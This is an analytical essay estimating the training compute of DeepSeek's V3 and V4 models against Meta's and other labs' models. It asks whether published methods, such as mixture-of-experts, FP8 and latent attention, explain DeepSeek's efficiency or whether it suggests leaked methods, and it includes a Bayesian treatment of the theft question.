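The last row shows that DeepSeek got no more work out of each chip than Meta did. Over all reported GPU-hours, DeepSeek averaged 3.3e14 FLOP per second per chip and Meta about 3.4e14. (DeepSeek's H800 calculates as fast as Meta's H100 but has slower links to other chips.) DeepSeek trained in FP8, which doubles the peak rate, while Meta used 16-bit numbers, but V3's experts made it harder to keep the chips busy. While training was running normally, Meta's chips sustained about 4e14 FLOP per second, or 41% of their 16-bit peak. Interruptions probably explain part of the difference between this rate and Meta's overall average, since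 Meta counted 466 of them in one 54-day period.

So FP8 kept the experts' overheads from cancelling out the saving in GPU-hours, but it doesn't explain why V3 took an eleventh as many as Meta's model. If V3's run would have taken 1.4 times as long in 16-bit numbers, as in the earlier example of a typical speedup, DeepSeek would have needed about 3.9 million GPU-hours, and Meta would still have used 8 times as many.

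Training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B took 7.0 million GPU-hours, 2.5 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, but only about 1.9 times as much computation. Each of DeepSeek's chips therefore delivered about 30% more FLOP per hour than Meta's, and FP8 may well be the reason.

The elevenfold gain that Sanderson and colleagues calculated from GPU-hours is therefore nearly the same in FLOP, so their switch of units happened not to matter here. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1-405B would have cost about $62 million, which is eleven times V3's cost but far less than the billions that people compared V3 with at the time.

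### Whether the measured gains reach elevenfold

The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls V3 extremely good per FLOP compared with its peers and asks which of the model's many innovations contributed most. The controlled experiments in earlier sections allow a rough answer, but first one has to decide how large a gain needs explaining.

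On text prediction alone, the two base models are almost equal. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives losses on the Pile, a mixed text collection, of 0.548 bits per byte for V3 and 0.542 for Llama 3.1-405B. Lower is better, so Llama is slightly ahead. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, this difference is equivalent to about 25% more compute, which reduces V3's compute-equivalent gain from 11.5x to about 9x at equal loss.

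The gain is much larger on benchmarks, because V3 scores 132 on the index and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives Meta's model 128. Going from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1-405B took Meta six times the compute and added 7 points. At that rate, 4 more points would take another 2.8x in compute, so V3's total gain over Meta's recipe would be about 30x. Rounding in the scores alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 20x to 50x.

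Post-training probably explains much of the difference between 9x and 30x. The index measures finished models, and DeepSeek trained the finished V3 partly on answers from one of its own R1 models. Meta chose simple post-training and avoided reinforcement learning, which it found less stable and harder to scale. Each company's choice of pre-training text may matter too, because text rich in mathematics and code can raise benchmark scores without improving the prediction of ordinary text. The 9x is therefore the better target for testing V3's design, though people usually quote the 11.5x.

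Fine-grained experts account for the largest gain. In the best measured comparison, by Ant Group, a model with about the same share of active parameters as V3 was 6 or 7 times as efficient as a dense one. V3 took over 600 times as much compute as that model. The formula Ant Group fitted to its experiments implies that the advantage grows with scale, reaching about 11x for a model like V3 at 1e24 FLOP. The comparison between V2 and Llama 3 70B is cruder, but it uses models of realistic size, and V2's sixfold advantage also supports a gain of this order.

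DeepSeek may also have had better data. Meta's text runs to the end of 2023, while DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, so DeepSeek may have benefited from up to a year of additional progress in data quality. At the rate measured for public datasets, that would be a gain of at most about 1.5x. The gain could be smaller because Meta prepared its data carefully. It removed duplicates at three levels, trained classifiers on Llama 2's judgements of quality, and tested different mixtures on small models before choosing one. The gain could also be larger if DeepSeek had found something that public datasets lack.

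The other items add little to the total. DeepSeek and Meta both used the AdamW optimizer, so it doesn't explain any difference between their models. Multi-token prediction and FP8 contribute almost nothing to a gain measured this way, and nobody has quantified latent attention's contribution.

Multiplying 7x by 1.5x gives 10.5x, which would account for DeepSeek's results, but the real figure is probably lower because combined gains are usually smaller than their product. In the experiment on seven years of recipes and datasets, data and model design together gave only slightly more than data alone. If the same happened here, better data might add almost nothing to the experts' 7x.

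A more careful estimate takes the gain from experts alone as the low end and the full product as the high end. With Ant Group's measured value, this gives a range of 7x to 10.5x. With the value from its formula, the range is 11x to about 16x. (Even the low end isn't guaranteed. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the combined gain was smaller than the largest separate one. But a change of text and a change of architecture should interfere with each other less than four parts of the same network do.)

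The 9x gain at equal loss falls inside the first range and slightly below the second. Published methods can therefore account for V3's base model, except for a factor of at most about 1.3 that DeepSeek may have had to find itself. With the usual figure of 11.5x, that factor is still at most about 1.6, which two or three modest improvements would cover.

This conclusion depends almost entirely on the mixture-of-experts design. If the design's true advantage at V3's scale were only 3x, better data would bring the total to 4.5x at most, leaving half of the gain unexplained. Nobody has checked this by training a dense model at this scale on V3's text. The developers who measured the 7x advantage also had a commercial interest in the design, though Meta, Alibaba and others have since been able to test it themselves.

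The benchmark lead is harder to explain this way, because it requires roughly another factor of 3 from post-training and the choice of training text. That isn't implausible, given the estimates of 5x to 30x for single post-training techniques. But no controlled experiment covers what DeepSeek did, and its training text is private, so the explanation for this part of V3's performance has to be taken largely on trust.

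### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

The best-known attempt to show that V3 was unsurprising came from one of DeepSeek's competitors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay about a week after the release of R1. His argument concerns the cost of reaching a given level of capability, and it goes as follows:

1. That cost has been falling by about 4x a year.
2. The leading American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were up to a year old in terms of when their developers trained them. An equally good new model should therefore cost 3 to 4 times less.
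3. V3 was not equally good. Its shortfall was worth about a factor of 2 in training cost, which Amodei considered generous to DeepSeek.
4. So a model like V3 should cost up to 4 × 2 = 8 times less than the American ones.

Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If it cost $30 million, DeepSeek-V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller drop than the cost trend would predict. He concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

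The 8x is the highest figure his premises allow. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 one or two months before it. He also describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, 7 to 10 months gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and doubling that gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3 would then be on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost between $25 million and $35 million. That range fits "a few $10M's", but so do higher costs that would put V3 somewhat ahead of the trend.

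The factor of 2 for lower quality is also open to question. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 132, between the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and the updated version from October at 133. V3 did better than the October version on competition mathematics (65% to 57% on one set of problems) and slightly worse on a programming test (48% to 52%). Amodei said that Claude remained well ahead in real-world coding and in its manner with users, which benchmarks capture poorly, and he may be right. But V3 was not clearly worse on the benchmarks. Without the factor of 2, the trend explains a saving of only 2 to 4 times, and V3 would be modestly ahead of the trend when compared with a model that cost $30 million.

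His 4x a year is a guess. He starts from his former team's 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year, says progress has probably sped up a good deal since then, and links to another estimate without stating its figure. His guess describes how fast costs fall, which includes gains from cheaper hardware and better use of it, so the gain from better algorithms must be lower. Still, estimates based on compute alone now range from about 3x to 10x a year, which makes 4x look moderate.

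Amodei had reasons to describe V3 as ordinary. His company competes with DeepSeek, and the stated purpose of his essay was to defend American export controls on chips. If V3 only continued a known trend, it didn't show that Chinese labs could do without large numbers of chips. He also argued that American companies would achieve the same savings on their own. But these motives gave him no reason to clear DeepSeek of theft, and he took no position in the essay on reports that it had distilled Western models. He also called V3's improvements to the KV cache and to mixture-of-experts innovative.

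Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers improvements that multiply the value of its compute, many by around 1.2x, some by 2x and a very few by 10x. If so, a good lab could find a remaining gain of 1.3x to 1.6x through its ordinary work. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he repeated that V3 fitted a decline of about 4x a year, measured against models half a year to a year older.

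Dario Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3. He argued that companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning on this scale, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and several labs could make a good reasoning model from a strong base model. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 was similar, at about $1 million. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train o1, so nobody can calculate a compute gap between o1 and R1, the two models whose similarity caused the alarm.

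### Epoch AI's six-month estimate

Even if V3 was ahead of the general trend, it wasn't necessarily ahead of the best labs. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by around six months in software efficiency. Epoch based this on a comparison of V3 with those labs' models but gave no calculation.

If efficiency improves 3x to 10x per year, six months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. If Epoch AI was right, a leading American lab could have trained a model as good as V3 in December 2024 with between 1e24 and 2e24 FLOP. V3 looked extraordinary partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had never disclosed how little compute their medium-sized models needed. Outsiders compared V3 with Llama 3.1-405B because Meta was the only American company that had published a full account of a model of this quality.

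This is a guess about companies that publish almost nothing, so it deserves little weight. It fits Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The index scores also suggest a short lag, since V3, released in December, scores between Anthropic's June and October releases.

### The same test on DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released its next generation of models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, in April 2026. V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* also gives the amount of training text, so the usual formula can be used to estimate the training compute.

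| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0e24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 FLOP |

These figures leave out attention, which would add about 13% for V3. The share could be different for the V4 models, which trained partly on much longer passages. The figures also leave out post-training, including the specialist models that DeepSeek used as teachers for V4.

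The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek's own base models. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model does better than V3.2's on most benchmarks in its internal tests. V3.2 builds on V3, so its training took at least 3.3e24 FLOP, about 1.3 times as much as V4-Flash. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved by only 3x a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 4 over the 16 months between V3 and V4. Part of V4-Flash's efficiency gain went into higher scores, and DeepSeek doesn't say how much compute that improvement is worth. But these figures don't require unusually fast progress.

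DeepSeek also trained V4-Flash, a small model, on a great deal of text, with over 2,400 tokens for each active parameter compared with 400 for V3. Developers do this so that the model takes less compute to run, but a larger model trained on less text would usually have performed better for the same training compute. DeepSeek's methods may therefore have become more efficient than V4-Flash's FLOP count suggests.

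Comparing V4-Pro with the frontier is harder because testers disagree. DeepSeek says V4-Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, which it interprets as a lag of 3 to 6 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimates a lag of about 8 months and likens V4-Pro's performance to GPT-5's.

CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which are not public. The model matched the best American models in mathematics, scoring 96% or 97% on three competitions. On PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI belongs to a government that accuses Chinese labs of theft, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas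 DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Understating DeepSeek's progress would also weaken the government's accusation.

How much compute one should expect V4-Pro to need depends on which of these estimates is used. With a lag of 3 months, a trend of 3x to 10x a year reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.8, so V4-Pro would be on trend if the American reference model had taken between 1.3e25 and 1.7e25 FLOP. With a lag of 8 months, the factor is 2.1 to 4.6, and the reference model could have taken between 2e25 and 4.5e25 FLOP. OpenAI and Google haven't published the compute for these models, so nobody can say with confidence whether V4-Pro has a compute gap larger than the trend explains. DeepSeek's more flattering benchmarks imply a shorter lag, which makes its model look more suspicious because there was less time for ordinary progress.

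Another difficulty is that V4-Flash's compute gap has grown since April, although its pre-training recipe has not become any more efficient. In July 2026, DeepSeek released a new version that *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes as a fine-tune, meaning further training of the existing model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it gained 17 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and reached 79%. The share of factual questions it answered correctly didn't change. The figure for pre-training compute is still 2.5e24 FLOP, so anyone who compares it with the new scores will find a larger gap.

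### Other Chinese labs

V3's compute is not unusual for a strong Chinese model. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0e24 FLOP. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 4.8e24 FLOP. Both are mixture-of-experts models, like V3. Because several labs got good results with similar designs and budgets, it is less likely that V3 depended on a hidden cluster or on something only DeepSeek had. The labs may have learned from the same sources, though, and outsiders can't check their token counts any better than DeepSeek's.

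Other disclosures are too incomplete for a reliable estimate of training compute. According to Epoch AI's records, the Chinese company Zhipu said it trained its 2024 model GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens, but the records contain no figure from Zhipu for the model's size. Epoch AI speculatively assumed 200 billion parameters, which gave an estimate of 1.2e25 FLOP. If GLM-4 used only 40 billion parameters for each token, the true figure would be 2.4e24 FLOP, a fifth as much.

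## Whether efficiency gains can rule out leaked methods

Published methods can account for most or all of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 saved over Llama 3.1-405B, but this doesn't show where DeepSeek got its methods. A compute-equivalent gain measures only how much compute a method saves, which is the same whether a lab invented the method or stole it.

### Why a gain can't identify its source

Suppose a lab's staff obtain an unpublished attention design from a rival, rename it and describe it in a technical report. Outsiders test the design, confirm that it saves compute and add it to their list of published methods. Those methods now explain the compute gap, so the lab looks innocent even though it stole the design. An honest lab can just as easily look guilty if it keeps one good idea secret, because published methods then can't explain its gap.

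Equal scores also do not show that two models use the same method. In November 2024, DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model that it compared with OpenAI's o1-preview. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew whether the two models used the same algorithm.

Yearly trends don't separate honest progress from theft either. Researchers fit them to released models, whose developers have already borrowed ideas from papers, new employees and perhaps leaks. If efficiency would improve 2.5x a year without leaks but improves 3x with them, a follower that benefits from leaks as much as everyone else will be exactly on the 3x trend.

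Giving each developer its own level of efficiency in a regression, as Mertens and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. A developer's estimated advantage combines the effects of its engineering, its data and any teacher models it used. The estimate also depends heavily on which models they include, so their results could be cited either to accuse DeepSeek or to defend it. Across all 809 models, their coefficients make DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Meta 4.8 times as efficient. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek comes out about 7 times as efficient as Meta.

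### How much an unexplained gap should raise suspicion

An unexplained gap could still be some evidence of theft if honest labs rarely have one. The following calculation uses invented inputs to show how much the strength of that evidence depends on how rare such gaps are among honest labs.

Suppose published methods explain all but a factor of 3 of a rival's compute gap, and a stolen method that the rival kept secret would typically save a factor of 2. Before looking at the gap, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival stole such a method. The calculation makes three assumptions:

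1. On a logarithmic scale, the unexplained gaps of honest labs follow a bell curve centred on 1x, with a standard deviation of σ.
2. The gaps of labs that stole a method follow a bell curve of the same width, centred on 2x.
3. There are no other explanations to consider, and σ already includes errors in the compute figures.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed gap is if the lab stole than if it didn't. With x as the logarithm of the unexplained gap and t as the logarithm of what theft adds, it is

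ratio = exp([x² − (x − t)²] / 2σ²)

Here x is log10(3) = 0.477 and t is log10(2) = 0.301, so the part in square brackets is 0.197. If σ is 0.5, the ratio is exp(0.197/(2 × 0.5²)), or about 1.5. The odds of theft rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 14%. If σ is 0.2, the ratio is about 11.7 and the probability rises to 56%.

| Spread σ | Two-thirds of honest labs fall within | Likelihood ratio for a 3x gap | Probability of theft after a 3x gap | Probability of theft after no gap |
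|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6x | 11.7 | 56% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 2x | 3.0 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 1.5 | 14% | 8% |
| 0.63 | 4.3x | 1.3 | 12% | 9% |

The same unexplained factor of 3 can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how much honest labs differ. The last column shows that a wide spread also weakens the defence. With σ at 0.5, the probability of theft falls only from 10% to 8% even when published methods explain a lab's entire gap.

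The available estimates suggest a wide spread. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer, which corresponds to a σ of 0.63. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the difference was 186-fold, or a σ of nearly 0.9. These figures probably exaggerate the spread among flagship models, because the sample contains many small models that developers tuned for particular tasks. But uncertainty about the yearly trend adds to it. If the reference model is a year old, Epoch AI's range of 2x to 50x a year corresponds to a σ of about 0.55, even if all labs are equally good.

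A σ as low as 0.2 is hard to believe, because only about one pair of honest labs in 70 would then differ by a factor of 5 or more. Yet GPT-5 used around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute for similar performance, and DeepSeek-V2 used about a sixth of Llama 3 70B's. People remember these pairs because they are striking, so they don't prove that large differences are common.

With σ at 0.5, an unexplained gap would have to reach about 115x to give a likelihood ratio of 10. The ratio is lower if stolen methods are worth less than 2x, as most single improvements seem to be. For a stolen method worth 1.2x, the size Amodei gives for the most frequent discoveries, a 3x gap gives a ratio of 1.1 with the wide spread and 2.4 with the narrow one.

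For V3's base model, the unexplained factor was at most about 1.3 or 1.6, depending on the measure. If it was that large, the observer's 10% would move to between 8% and 14%, whichever spread one chooses. V3's efficiency is therefore almost no evidence about whether DeepSeek secretly used a stolen method, and the calculation doesn't cover the possibility that DeepSeek stole the methods it published.

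### The history of latent attention

Finding out who discovered a method requires looking at its history, including whether anyone used it earlier and whether the lab published cruder versions or tests of alternatives. It also matters whether others can inspect the method and reproduce its results, and whether competitors treated it as new.

DeepSeek can give a good account of where its latent attention design came from. It published the design with V2 in May 2024 (Epoch AI dates the paper to June), about seven months before V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a team spent several months and many GPU-hours developing the design, and that it caught the attention of many leading American labs. Those labs would have had less reason for interest if they had already been using the same design.

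Amodei's praise for DeepSeek's work on the KV cache is also some evidence that DeepSeek didn't copy the method, because as the head of a competing lab he was better placed than most outsiders to recognise a copy. But he also wrote that American labs would adopt DeepSeek's improvements to the extent that they hadn't already discovered them. His praise therefore doesn't rule out that an American lab had a similar idea and kept it secret.

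Anyone can download V3 and confirm that its latent attention compresses keys and values as DeepSeek describes. This proves that the method is real, but not that DeepSeek invented it. Still, publishing a stolen method is risky, because the lab it was taken from can recognise it. None of the accusers in this dispute has named a lab that used latent attention before DeepSeek.

### The history of fine-grained experts

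Fine-grained experts have the clearest public history. Dai and colleagues described them in January 2024 as a change to older Google designs, and compared them with those designs in small models before building larger models. DeepSeek then used fine-grained experts in V2 and V3. Krajewski and colleagues, a group with no frontier model of its own, studied smaller experts at about the same time. If two groups can reach similar ideas from the same published work, a leak isn't needed to explain either group's work. Ant Group's later experiments confirmed the savings.

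One detail of V3's design also fits DeepSeek's circumstances better than an American lab's. V3 sends each token to experts on at most 4 servers. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek chose this rule because of the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. To comply with export rules, Nvidia had reduced the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek compensated with fast connections between servers, then designed the routing around the speeds it had. American labs could buy the unrestricted chip, so they had less need for this rule, and DeepSeek is less likely to have stolen it from one of them.

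### The history of FP8 training

DeepSeek has the weakest claim to originality in FP8 training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's software had supported it for some time, and claim only that no open large model had used it before V3. Patel and colleagues say that leading American labs had been training in FP8 for a while. Those labs must have accumulated unpublished practical knowledge, and some of it could have leaked.

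On the other hand, DeepSeek left an unusually detailed record of its work on low-precision numbers. It published comparisons at two model sizes and released its multiplication software. Zhao and colleagues also describe a format that stored the logarithms of numbers. In models with about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than FP8 for the same number of bits, but DeepSeek dropped it because converting numbers to and from it could have added 50 to 100% to communication time. A lab that copies a finished method has no failed attempts like this to report. It could invent some, but it would need to understand the subject well enough to make them plausible.

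Even proof that DeepSeek had copied its FP8 methods wouldn't support the theft argument, since FP8 can't explain a gap measured in FLOP.

A developer may also get a method with a supplier's help, rather than by inventing or stealing it. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote to Lutnick in January 2026 that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek make training much more efficient. He based this on documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to the letter, DeepSeek wasn't on any American blacklist at the time, and Nvidia gave it the standard technical support for a commercial partner.

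If so, some of DeepSeek's skill in using its chips came from Nvidia, which made them. But the letter doesn't name any method that Nvidia's engineers worked on. It quotes Nvidia's records on the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3. Both also appear in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, so this part of the records may just summarise what DeepSeek had published.

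### What officials and researchers have alleged

Most public accusations against DeepSeek concern the outputs of American models rather than training methods. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. Moolenaar's letter accuses DeepSeek more broadly of stealing intellectual property from American AI companies, but doesn't identify a stolen method.

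Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the opposite account, saying that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's published work. LeCun had long argued for open research, and DeepSeek's success helped his case. His description does match the history of fine-grained experts, since DeepSeek's paper names the Google designs that the company modified.

The dispute over R1 shows how replication can help settle such a question. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from its models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that when DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to *Nature*, it told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It admitted that the base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said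 he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't copied OpenAI's examples. But other labs had tried DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's answers.

Replication was affordable in this case because turning V3 into R1 cost only $294,000, according to DeepSeek. The replication showed that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had copied them. DeepSeek has not published the training data that might settle the question.

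### Methods that a lab leaves out

A lab decides what goes into its technical reports, so DeepSeek could have described latent attention at length and left out a stolen method that mattered more. Evidence that its published methods had legitimate origins would not rule this out.

Replication can limit how much compute a leaked method could have saved. Suppose an independent lab uses every method a rival has disclosed, trains on text of similar quality, and needs 1.3 times the compute the rival reported to match the rival's model. The rival's undisclosed methods then reduced its compute by at most a factor of about 1.3. The true figure may be lower, because the independent lab had less practice with the disclosed methods. It could be higher only if the independent lab used good ideas that the rival lacked.

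Replication puts only a loose limit on how much a secret method could have contributed to V3. DeepSeek's training text is private, so a replicator who fell short wouldn't know whether the cause was a missing method or worse text. Replications of single parts avoid this problem. In Ant Group's comparison, for example, the mixture-of-experts model and the dense model were trained on the same text, and the mixture-of-experts design alone gave a gain of 6x or 7x. If that gain holds at V3's scale, a secret method could explain little of the 9x that V3 saved at equal loss.

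Fully open models provide another check, because outsiders can inspect their code and training text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how labs with little compute stay competitive, notes that one such model, Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Some of its training used other models' outputs, so better methods alone may have saved less than a factor of 6. But a large saving clearly doesn't require a hidden method.

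### Whether DeepSeek could have done the research itself

A compute gap includes only the compute used for the final training run, but discovering a method takes many earlier experiments. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. If DeepSeek had too few chips for these experiments, its published history would be hard to believe.

The experiments that DeepSeek has described used little compute. For example, the four training runs in its FP8 tests took about 2.7e23 FLOP in total, assuming the two models had 2.8 billion and 21 billion active parameters, as earlier DeepSeek models of about the same sizes did. That is 8% of the compute for V3's final run, and the 2,048 chips that trained V3 could have completed all four runs in less than a week.

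DeepSeek must have run many more experiments than it published, but even those 2,048 chips, which provide about 17.9 million GPU-hours a year, could have run many of them. If DeepSeek had used five times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, the two together would have taken 16.7 million GPU-hours.

DeepSeek probably had many more chips than that. Patel and colleagues estimate that it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were presumably H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell in China. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and both companies used them for trading and customer service as well as research. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted exports.

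The figure of 50,000 is one firm's estimate, and Amodei cautions that it may not be true. He had cited it in interviews as 50,000 H100s, but later corrected this because the reports described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Zhao and colleagues say that regulations limited the network they built for V3 to just over 2,000 GPUs, though DeepSeek could have had more GPUs elsewhere. The 10,000 H800s alone would provide 31 times as many GPU-hours in a year as V3's final run used.

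Amodei guessed that the number of chips DeepSeek had was within a factor of 2 or 3 of what the major American AI companies had. He concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained by resources than they were, and that it used its spare chips to develop the ideas behind its models. Having 50,000 chips, which some people cited as proof that DeepSeek was hiding something, would therefore also be a reason to believe that it did its own research.

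Efficiency gains are harder to defend as an explanation for other Chinese labs' models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways such labs might keep up.

The first is to invent better methods than richer labs do. A shortage of chips may encourage labs to try risky ideas that save compute, and Epoch AI cites latent attention as evidence of DeepSeek's good judgement in research. But richer labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore doubts that poorer labs invent faster overall.

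The second is to copy what richer labs have found. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and outsiders can work out a method from hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible may help, as when several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But richer labs can also learn from poorer ones, for example by reading DeepSeek's papers.

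It is hard to say whether this kind of copying counts as a leak. A researcher who remembers which approaches failed at a former employer can save a new employer months of work without taking any files. Depending on the contract and the country, this may count as using ordinary experience or as breaching trade secrets. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek recruited only in China, often straight from universities, so it may have had less access to such knowledge than its competitors. The Hoover Institution traced the contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found a core team of 31 people, nearly all of whom worked on research and engineering. We would expect a stable team like this if DeepSeek developed its methods over several years.

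The third way is to train on the outputs of stronger models, which Epoch AI thinks could cut the compute needed several-fold. Even so, it weakly guesses that the three methods together don't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in total compute. This isn't evidence against DeepSeek's account of V3, because the innocent explanation doesn't require DeepSeek to be better at research than OpenAI. DeepSeek only needs to have found a few good improvements and combined them with published ones.

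MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could steal finished methods at will, they would need fewer experiments. They might still have to test what they stole, so this is only mild evidence that they do their own research.

### What would defeat the innocent explanation

The innocent explanation would become much less likely if a large gap survived replication. Suppose several independent labs used every method a follower had disclosed, on text of similar quality, and all needed about five times the compute that the follower reported. If their results agreed closely, the spread among honest labs would be small for this comparison. With σ = 0.2, an unexplained factor of 5 gives a likelihood ratio of about 62, which would raise the observer's probability of a leak from 10% to 87%.

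That 87% would still be too high, because the calculation leaves out explanations other than theft and chance. The same gap could arise if the follower invented something and kept it secret, used more chips than were counted, or distilled another lab's model. Replication can show that the disclosed methods don't fully explain the gap, but identifying what else contributed requires other evidence.

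Specific details can be much better evidence of copying than a compute gap. Muon, for example, adjusts its steps with three constants, each given to four decimal places. Other values would also work, so two labs working separately would be very unlikely to choose the same three. Muon is public, and anyone may use it. But if a lab had kept such a method secret and the same constants appeared in a rival's code, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence, even if the method saved only 10% of the compute.

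The case for a leak would be stronger if the rival's model suddenly contained another company's unpublished design and the rival had no record of developing it. Independent discovery normally leaves earlier versions, failed variants and small test runs, which the lab could show to an investigator even if it had never published them. If there were none, the investigator could use copied files, access logs or staff testimony to establish how the rival got the method.

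Nobody has publicly presented evidence of this kind about latent attention, fine-grained experts or DeepSeek's FP8 training. That counts in DeepSeek's favour, but less than it would in a more open industry. To prove that DeepSeek stole a secret method, an American lab would have to reveal that it had the method and roughly how it worked, and it might prefer to keep the secret.
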